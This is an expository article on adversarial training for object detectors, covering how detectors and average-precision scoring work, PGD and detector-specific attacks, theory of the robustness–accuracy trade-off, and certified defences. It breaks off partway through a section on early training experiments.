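# Adversarial training for object detection: robustness gains, clean-accuracy costs and open limits

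## How object detectors, adversarial attacks and adversarial training work

An object detector is a model that tries to find every object of interest in an image, and it outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object it finds. Cars, security cameras and inspection systems rely on detectors. Like other neural networks, detectors are vulnerable to small changes in their input. An attacker who changes each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice can make a good detector miss nearly everything in the picture. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, generates such images during training and adjusts the model so that it detects objects in them more accurately.

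Researchers developed adversarial training for image classifiers, which give one label per image. The method has to be adapted for detectors, which produce many outputs of different kinds for each image. Detectors trained this way usually score worse on unaltered photographs. It is hard to judge whether the protection justifies this loss of accuracy, or whether it holds against attacks not used in training, without knowing how a detector produces its boxes and how benchmarks score them.

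### From pixels to labelled boxes

Faster R-CNN, first described by Ren, He and colleagues (2015) in *Faster R-CNN*, is a convenient example because its steps are easy to separate and it is widely used. Attack papers use it and YOLOv3 more than any other detectors, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the input to Faster R-CNN is a photograph, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, of two dogs on a lawn.

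The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (13 in the version built on the VGG-16 network) that turns pixels into features. The backbone outputs a grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions, each holding 512 numbers that summarise the surrounding part of the image. Ren and colleagues started with a backbone already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and this is still the usual way to build a detector.

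Next come the candidate boxes. At every grid position the detector places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 for this photograph. For each anchor a small network outputs an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box holds an object of any kind, together with four numbers that move and stretch the anchor to fit. Two of the four, for the horizontal direction, are

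$$t_x = (x - x_a)/w_a, \qquad t_w = \log(w/w_a),$$

where $x$ and $w$ are the centre and width of the predicted box and $x_a$ and $w_a$ those of the anchor. If the anchor is 128 pixels wide, an output of $t_x = 0.25$ shifts the box 32 pixels to the right, and $t_w = 0.405$ widens it to 192 pixels. The vertical pair works the same way.

Many of these candidates cover the same dog. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates, measuring overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. With a threshold of 0.7, about 2,000 proposals remain, and Faster R-CNN passes the best 300 or so to its second stage. That stage uses the features inside each proposal to output a probability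 for every class, including "background", and a further correction to the box. After a last round of non-maximum suppression, two boxes labelled "dog" should remain. The parts of the detector after the backbone that turn features into boxes, labels and scores are called the detection head.

Detection accuracy depends substantially on both the scores and the box corrections, so an attacker has at least two targets. Ren and colleagues switched off each in turn at test time, in the proposal network of a detector trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. Without the box corrections, accuracy fell from 56.8 to 52.1 on a 0-to-100 scale. Without the scores, and with only 100 randomly chosen proposals kept, it fell from 55.1 to 44.6.

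During training a loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the boxes that human annotators drew. Winter and colleagues split the loss of a modern detector into three parts. The classification loss is

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\sum_{a \in M} \log p_a(c_a),$$

where $M$ is the set of anchors matched to real objects, $c_a$ is the true class of the object that anchor $a$ covers, and $p_a(c_a)$ is the probability that the detector gives to that class. Giving "dog" a probability of 0.9 on a real dog costs 0.11; giving it 0.1 costs 2.3. The localisation loss compares the four numbers of each matched box with the true ones,

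$$L_{\text{box}} = \sum_{a \in M} \big[ s(\Delta x_a) + s(\Delta y_a) + s(\Delta w_a) + s(\Delta h_a) \big],$$

where each $\Delta$ is the gap between the true and the predicted value, and the function $s$ squares small gaps and grows only linearly for large ones, so that one wild box does not swamp the rest. The objectness loss,

$$L_{\text{object}} = -\sum_{a \in M} \log o_a \; - \sum_{a \notin M} \log (1 - o_a),$$

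runs over all candidates, including the thousands that cover only grass, and penalises a high objectness score $o_a$ on background as well as a low one on a dog.

In the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN, an anchor counts as matched, or positive, if its overlap (IoU) with a real box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is negative if its IoU is below 0.3 for every real box. Anchors that are neither don't affect training. Because negatives vastly outnumber positives, Ren and colleagues computed the loss on a random sample of 256 anchors per image, at most half of them positive. They weighted the two parts of this stage's loss to be about equal and added them.

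Other detectors combine these components differently. A two-stage detector, like Faster R-CNN, proposes regions first and then classifies and refines each one. A one-stage detector, such as SSD, FCOS or the YOLO family, predicts classes and boxes directly from the feature grid in a single pass. A transformer detector outputs a fixed number of predictions and, during training, matches each real object to exactly one of them. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) used this approach in its model, DETR, to remove the need for both anchors and non-maximum suppression.

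### How a benchmark scores the boxes

A classifier's score is the share of images it labels correctly. A detector's score is a more complicated measure, average precision (AP). Nearly every result on adversarial training for detectors is a difference between two AP values, so a small example will help.

*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, sets out the rules of the benchmark that made average precision (AP) standard. For each class, the evaluation software ranks all predictions across the test set by confidence and checks them in that order. A prediction is correct if its IoU with a real object of that class is above 0.5 and no earlier prediction has claimed that object, so five boxes on one dog count as one correct detection and four false ones. Real objects that no box claims are misses. AP at this threshold is called AP50.

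Suppose the test set contains two dogs, A and B, and the detector outputs three "dog" boxes. Precision is the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real dogs found so far.

| Rank | Confidence | Where the box lies | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | dog A, IoU 0.80 | correct | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | a sack on the grass | wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 |
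| 3 | 0.60 | dog B, IoU 0.60 | correct | 2/3 | 2/2 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Before measuring the area, the software fills dips in the curve by replacing each precision with the highest value at the same or greater recall, as *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes. For example, if the adjusted precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 from there to full recall, AP50 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.833, usually written as 83.3.

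Toolkits differ slightly in how they measure the area under the curve. PASCAL VOC sampled the curve at 11 recall values until 2010 and has used every data point since, while COCO samples 101 points. *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020) also notes this difference. The same three boxes score 84.8 with 11 points and 83.5 with 101, so the sampling method alone can cause a one-point gap between papers.

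If an attack makes the detector miss dog B, the third row disappears and recall never passes one half. Precision counts as zero at every recall level the detector does not reach, a convention that *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes for COCO-style scoring, so AP50 drops from 83.3 to 50. Losing a more confident correct detection lowers AP50 further. If the detector misses dog A instead, the sack heads the list, precision at a recall of one half is only 1/2, and AP50 drops to 25.

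A wrong label can lower a detector's score more than a missing box. If the detector still boxes dog B but labels it "cat", the dog class loses the detection, as it does when the box is missing, and the cat class gains a false detection at confidence 0.60. If the test set has only one real cat, which the detector finds at confidence 0.55, the mislabelled dog outranks it and the cat class's average precision falls from 100 to 50. Mean average precision (mAP), the average over the two classes, is 91.7 before the attack, 75 with dog B missing and 50 with dog B mislabelled.

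An attack can make a detection fail by shifting its box until the IoU with the object falls below the threshold. If a box 100 pixels wide shifts 33 pixels sideways from a perfect match, its IoU is 0.504, which still passes a threshold of 0.5. At 34 pixels the IoU is 0.493, and the detection counts as both a false positive and a missed object. COCO's main score is stricter because it averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. At the 0.75 threshold, the same box can shift only 14 pixels and still pass.

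### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. Winter and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, \theta, y), \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\delta$ the change. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The condition on the right says that no pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which is what "l-infinity norm" means in practice. Other norms limit the change over the image as a whole, and patch attacks drop the limit on size altogether and confine the change to one region, such as a printed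 sticker.

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the subject:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss. PGD keeps only its sign, so each step moves every pixel up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel whose total change falls outside the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, then stays at 128. If the sign flips later, the pixel can come back down. The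 fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

To test how well PGD approximates the worst-case attack, Mądry and colleagues ran it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points inside the allowed set. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They tested only small classifiers on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and they acknowledged that gradient methods could miss isolated points with higher loss. A model's score under PGD is therefore an upper bound on its robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it.

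PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that it needs full access to the target model's parameters, which it uses to compute gradients. An attacker without that access can compute the altered image on a different model and hope that it also fools the target.

### The ways a detector can fail

An attack on a classifier can only change the label, but an attack on a detector can cause several kinds of error. Surveys by Winter and colleagues and by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, 2024) list much the same ones. An attacker can make an object vanish from the output, for instance by lowering the objectness scores of every candidate box on it, or make the detector report an object where there is none by raising those scores over background. The attacker can also make the detector mislabel an object, such as calling a dog a cat, or label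 it correctly but put the box in the wrong place. An attacker with no preference among these errors raises the whole training loss, which produces some mixture of them.

Some attacks target non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. Daedalus, reviewed by Winter and colleagues, shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so the step removes none of them and the output fills with false detections. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed boxes so that the step keeps them and removes the well-placed ones. PhantomSponges floods the step with nonexistent objects until the detector slows down, which is a problem for a real-time system even if the boxes are accurate. Detectors without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR, do not have this weakness. Similarly, attacks on the region proposal network do not apply to one-stage detectors, which do not have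 one.

An attack on a detector's labels also tends to spoil its boxes, and vice versa. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) gives two reasons. Both tasks use the same backbone features, so corrupting those features affects both. Non-maximum suppression also uses class scores and box positions together to decide which detections to keep, so an error in the scores changes which boxes are kept, and an error in the boxes changes which labels are kept.

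*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) breaks down the errors of a two-stage, a one-stage and a transformer detector before and after a PGD attack on the classification loss alone. In all three, the attack mainly caused the detector to miss objects and to mistake background for objects. Confusion between classes, the only error a classifier can make, played a smaller part.

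### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

For a classifier, Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to each training image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch, the program holds the parameters fixed while it runs a few steps of PGD on the images, then holds the altered images fixed while it takes one gradient step on the parameters. The next batch needs a new attack because the model has changed. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in normal training, and much later work tries to reduce this computation.

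If the inner maximum in this formula is small for every image, no allowed attack can succeed, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. But training uses only PGD's approximation of the maximum, so the guarantee is only as good as that approximation, and it does not cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$. In the original experiments, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, labelled 46% of the images correctly under their strongest attack. They also found that robust networks need markedly more capacity than networks that only have to handle unaltered images.

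To move to detection, replace the classifier's loss with the detector's. For an image with $K$ objects Li and colleagues add up two errors per object:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( e_k^{\text{label}} + e_k^{\text{box}} \big),$$

where $e_k^{\text{label}}$ is the labelling error on object $k$, with objectness folded in, and $e_k^{\text{box}}$ the error in the position of its box. Zhang and Wang point out that the classifier is a special case: let the only box be the whole image and give it one label, and the old formula comes back.

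The inner problem is harder with more than one object. Each pixel in the altered image can move in only one direction, but the gradients of up to $2K$ loss terms can point in different directions. Suppose that at some pixel the labelling loss has a gradient of +3 and the box loss a gradient of −2. The sum is +1, so PGD raises the pixel value, which lowers the box loss. The altered image is then a strong attack on the labels but a weak one on the boxes, and the detector learns to resist label attacks better than box attacks. The first detector experiments centered on which loss to attack during training. Crowded images also create an imbalance, since a class with ten objects contributes ten times as many loss terms as a class with one.

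The loss is also less closely tied to the score, because PGD raises the training loss, which includes neither non-maximum suppression nor the ranking by confidence. Two attacks that raise the loss equally can therefore produce quite different mAP values, so careful studies report several attacks. In a transformer detector, the loss itself can change from one PGD step to the next, because the matching of predictions to real objects depends on the predictions themselves.

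### Datasets, budgets and undefended detectors

Most of the experiments use two photograph datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, including people, cars, dogs and potted plants. Studies usually train on 16,551 images from the 2007 and 2012 editions, test on 4,952 images from 2007 and report AP50. MS-COCO is larger and harder. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes the collection of 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects, using searches for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid photographs of a single object. The images contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Detection studies usually train on about 118,000 of them, with 80 classes, and test on 5,000.

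Attack budgets also follow conventions. Attacks on VOC usually have an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, written 8/255, or about 3% of the range. On COCO, Li and colleagues used 4/255, following common practice on ImageNet. However, the reported $\epsilon$ is not always the maximum total change to a pixel. Winter and colleagues found one published attack in which it limits each step instead, and another in which a setting of 5 produced changes of up to 7. Two papers that both report $\epsilon = 5$ may therefore have allowed different maximum changes.

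Li and colleagues measured how these budgets affect undefended detectors. They used a 20-step PGD attack with full access to the model and a step size of a quarter of the budget. The attack targeted the labelling loss (a classification attack), the box-position loss (a localisation attack), or both together, with weights that correct for class imbalance. All values are AP50. DN-DETR is a variant of DETR that trains faster.

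| Detector | Dataset, budget | Clean images | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | VOC, 8/255 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC, 8/255 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, 4/255 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | COCO, 4/255 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | COCO, 4/255 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

A white-box attack cuts Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 80.4 to 0.1 on VOC, and half the perturbation budget is enough to do the same on COCO. The type of detector makes little difference. SSD, FCOS and DN-DETR keep the most AP50, around five points, when the attack targets only the box positions. Since an undefended detector scores close to zero under a white-box attack of this strength, nearly every point of AP50 that adversarial training preserves under the same attack is a gain. Adversarial training also lowers AP50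 on clean images, where the undefended baselines are 80.4 on VOC and 62.2 on COCO.

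## Theory: why robustness can cost accuracy on clean images

Theorists disagree about why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Some have constructed problems in which no model can be both accurate and robust. Others argue that real photographs do not resemble those problems, and that the loss comes from a shortage of data or from flaws in current training methods. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, often with only two classes, so it is at most weak evidence about detectors.

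### A problem where no classifier can have both

The best-known construction comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

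The first feature is reliable, matching the label 95% of the time when $p = 0.95$. Each of the others is a random number whose mean is shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$, so it is nearly useless alone. But averaging many of them reduces the noise. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. This is more accurate than the reliable feature, so ordinary training will use the weak features.

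Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. This hardly matters to the reliable feature, whose values are +1 and −1. It is enough, though, to move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that against this attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

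$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A model with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The 19% comes from counting examples. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of them. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all examples must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the cases where they disagree with the reliable one. In the other 95% of examples, the attacker reverses the weak features and creates the same disagreement. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time here too, and is wrong when it does. It classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, or 19% of all examples.

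A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness here lowers clean accuracy by between four and five points. More data would not help, because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one differ even with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues tested this on real images by training classifiers on datasets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, presumably because the altered images served as extra data. As the datasets grew, the robust models became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. This fits the construction, but other explanations also predict a drop in clean accuracy.

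### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The robust error is the share of examples that the classifier $f$ gets wrong under at least one allowed attack. The natural error is the share of examples that it gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of examples that it gets right without an attack, but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed attack to push them across.

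Reducing one term can raise the other. For example, points on a line from 0 to 1 could have labels that alternate between negative and positive in strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every strip has a natural error of 0, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of an edge, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no decision boundary, so its robust error is also 50%, which is lower than that of the accurate classifier.

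Zhang and colleagues turned the identity into a training method, TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X'))/\lambda\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image $X$. The second penalises any difference between the model's output on the clean image and its output on the worst altered version $X'$. (The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has no clean term, and compares the output on the altered image with the true label.) The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a small network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack:

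| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, the same sweep lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the size of the tradeoff depends heavily on the task.

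The robust accuracy figures are also somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% for a larger TRADES network under 20-step PGD, but the same network scores 53.1% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

### Robust learning can need far more data

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, the training set may be too small to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points that scatter around opposite centres in $d$ dimensions. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For robustness to changes of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate, they proved that every learning algorithm does little better than guessing unless the number of examples exceeds roughly

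$$\frac{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

and that about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough. A classifier learned from one example is very noisy in every coordinate. On ordinary test points those errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can push each coordinate in the direction of its error, and then they add up.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, where every feature is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs hardly more examples than it would for clean accuracy, because rounding erases the attack. Handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, are close to this case, but CIFAR-10 images are not. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked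 test images right.

*It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys later work on closing this gap. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard used 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training images.

COCO and PASCAL VOC are far smaller than even ImageNet's usual training set of about 1.28 million images. Detectors also take larger inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a 1000 by 600 photograph has 1.8 million, which would multiply $\sqrt{d}$ by about 24. That factor is probably too pessimistic, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and each COCO image contains several labelled objects. Nobody has proved that the formula applies to photographs, either. Still, the small datasets and large inputs make borrowed data attractive, and a backbone trained adversarially on ImageNet has already learned from over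 ten times as many images as COCO contains.

### The case that the trade-off is not inherent

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether image classes overlap. For every training image in four datasets, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference at any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the closest such pair differed by 0.212, or 54/255, far more than an attacker could change with the usual budget of 8/255. In a subset of ImageNet, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, the minimum was 0.180 against a budget of 0.005.

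They then proved that if classes lie at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays so under every change of size up to $r$. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the closest member. A dog picture is at distance 0 from the set of dog pictures and at least $2r$ from the set of cat pictures. A change smaller than $r$ shifts each distance by less than $r$, so the dog set is still nearer. The proof doesn't apply to the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem because its classes overlap. The reliable feature is sometimes wrong, and the bell curves of the weak features have infinite tails.

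Yang and colleagues therefore blamed training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, helped. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised a TRADES network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network still scored about nine percentage points below an ordinary one on clean images.

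The theorem shows only that a good classifier exists. Building it requires measuring an image's distance to the complete set of possible dog pictures, which nobody has, so the result is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more data. It also conflicts less with Tsipras and colleagues than it appears to, because they allowed that a perfect classifier might exist for a given benchmark. They argued that networks may still get their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when robust training takes those features away.

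### Newer theory and the current gap

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far robustness to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ can move the decision boundary in two-class problems. If the model can represent any boundary, the best robust classifier's boundary lies within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the most accurate one, or within a constant times $\epsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth. The loss of accuracy depends on how many images fall between the two boundaries. The paper also proves a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples required can grow as fast as $1/\epsilon^{3d}$, which is impractical for images.

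*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The theorem covers a simplified transformer that learns to classify from examples in its input. It is compatible with the result of Morris and colleagues because the fixed loss may depend on $\epsilon$, and they showed only that the displacement shrinks as $\epsilon$ does.

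For the size of the gap in practice, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. For the three l-infinity benchmarks, which contain 166 of them, the results were:

| Benchmark and budget | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Average gap to ordinary models of matched design | Most robust model: clean / under AutoAttack |
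|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5 | −7.6 | 93.6 / 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6 | −17.5 | 75.1 / 44.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1 | −8.5 | 78.8 / 62.1 |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the baseline. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0. The ImageNet gap is probably understated, because many of its baselines come from older training recipes that newer ones have beaten.

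Adversarially trained networks have improved considerably, which these averages don't show. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, while the leading network has 93.7% and 73.7%. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together with larger networks and vastly more data, which suggests that the early losses in clean accuracy were avoidable. There may still be a ceiling at some higher level. A smaller network on the same leaderboard, trained without adversarial examples, has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, and the best ordinarily trained models reach 99.5% clean accuracy.

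### What carries over to detectors

Since classification is a special case of detection, every impossibility result for classifiers also holds for some detection problem. Schmidt and colleagues noted that any harder problem that can simulate their two-class model needs at least as much data. No one can therefore prove that detectors always avoid the trade-off, but no theorem shows how large it must be on VOC or COCO.

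The TRADES identity applies to detection when errors are counted per object, because an object missed under attack was either already missed on the clean image or found there and lost to the attack. It does not apply to mAP, because a false detection in one photograph can outrank a real object in another. The TRADES proof covers only two-class classification, and Zhang and colleagues called their extension to more classes a heuristic. No comparable bound links a detector's training loss to its mAP under attack.

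I think the separation argument is the hardest to transfer.

A detector can be both accurate and robust only if images with different correct answers are far apart, and in detection the correct answer includes every small object in the scene. If a distant bird differs from the grey sky behind it by 10/255, an attacker with a budget of 5/255 can turn the photographs with and without the bird into the same image, and no detector can be right about both. Yang and colleagues measured only datasets with one label per image, which leaves open how often such cases occur in VOC or COCO. Box positions are less of a problem, since a box can shift some way before its IoU falls below 0.5. Experiments have measured a conflict between clean and attacked images inside detectors, but they can't show that every detector must have it.

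### What a guarantee for a detector looks like

A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no change within the budget can alter the answer. For classifiers the common method is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most frequent label. *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius, in the l2 norm, as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(E_0) - \Phi^{-1}(E_1)\big),$$

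where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function, $E_0$ a lower bound on the share of the top label and $E_1$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. With $\sigma = 0.25$, at least 90% of copies labelled "dog" and at most 5% "cat", the radius is 0.37.

Averaging works badly for boxes. If half the noisy copies of an image yield a box on the left dog and half yield one on the right dog, the mean box lies on the grass between them. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median instead. It makes 2,000 noisy copies of the image, removes most of the noise with a denoising network and runs an unmodified detector on each copy. It then groups the boxes by label and location and sorts them, so that the same dog occupies the same place in every list. For each box coordinate, it returns the median of the 2,000 values.

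An attack of l2 size $\epsilon$ can move that median only as far as the percentiles

$$\Phi\big(-\epsilon/\sigma\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\big(\epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

of the values on the unattacked image. With $\epsilon = 0.36$ and $\sigma = 0.25$ these are the 7.5th and the 92.5th, which in practice widen slightly to allow for sampling error. If the left edge of the dog's box falls between pixels 190 and 210 in the middle 85% of the copies, no attack within the budget can push the reported edge outside that range.

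The last step finds the worst box the four ranges permit. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, the median box matches it, and each edge can move 10 pixels either way. The worst box is then 80 by 80, with an IoU of 0.64, so the detection is certifiably correct at a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move 15 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.49 and the detection can't be certified at that threshold. The label must also stay the same across its whole range. Certified AP counts only the boxes that pass, and compares their number with the largest number of detections an attack could produce.

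On COCO, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's AP50 on clean images from 48.7 to 31.9, and its certified AP50 was 4.2. Faster R-CNN had a higher clean AP50 before smoothing, 50.5, but a certified AP50 of 1.5. These certificates cover only perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 0.36. Changing every value in a 1000 by 600 photograph by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 42, more than a hundred times larger. The smoothed detector is probably more robust than its certificate guarantees, since an actual attack within the 0.36 limit reduced recall by only 1.1%, though that attack estimated its gradients from just five noisy samples. Smoothing also requires 2,000 detector runs per image, which rules out real-time use.

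Later certificates cover narrower cases. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses no random noise. It passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network to get a range for each box coordinate, then uses those ranges to compute a lower bound on the IoU. The detector it is tested on finds one runway per image, and the method does not yet handle non-maximum suppression. *COMMIT* (2024) uses median smoothing to certify three-dimensional boxes from multi-sensor systems against changes to the scene rather than to individual pixels.

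*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) still describes certified defences for detectors as at an early stage, and names IoU matching, non-maximum suppression and box regression as the obstacles. Its detector limits how fast the features and class scores can change with the input, but leaves the box outputs unconstrained and offers no certificate.

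## First experiments: attacking classification and localisation during training

Zhang and Wang adapted adversarial training from classifiers to detectors in 2019. The training attack could raise the label loss, the box loss or their sum. In their experiments, attacking the sum produced the detector with the lowest clean accuracy and the least protection against label attacks, even though it was the obvious choice. Later work has mostly kept their basic method but differed on which losses to attack and how to weight them. All scores below are AP50, averaged over classes.

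### How the two losses interfere

An attack on one task also harms the other. Zhang and Wang examined an undefended SSD detector's outputs before non-maximum suppression to measure how much of this harm comes from the shared backbone features. They kept the candidates whose reference box overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.5, and recorded how often the label was right and how well the predicted box fitted. A one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered both measures, whether it targeted the label loss or the box loss.

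The two attacks are still far from interchangeable. Zhang and Wang computed the gradient of each loss at every pixel of an image and plotted one against the other. The points did not lie along a diagonal, as they would if the same changes to the image raised both losses, and the gradients also differed in typical size.

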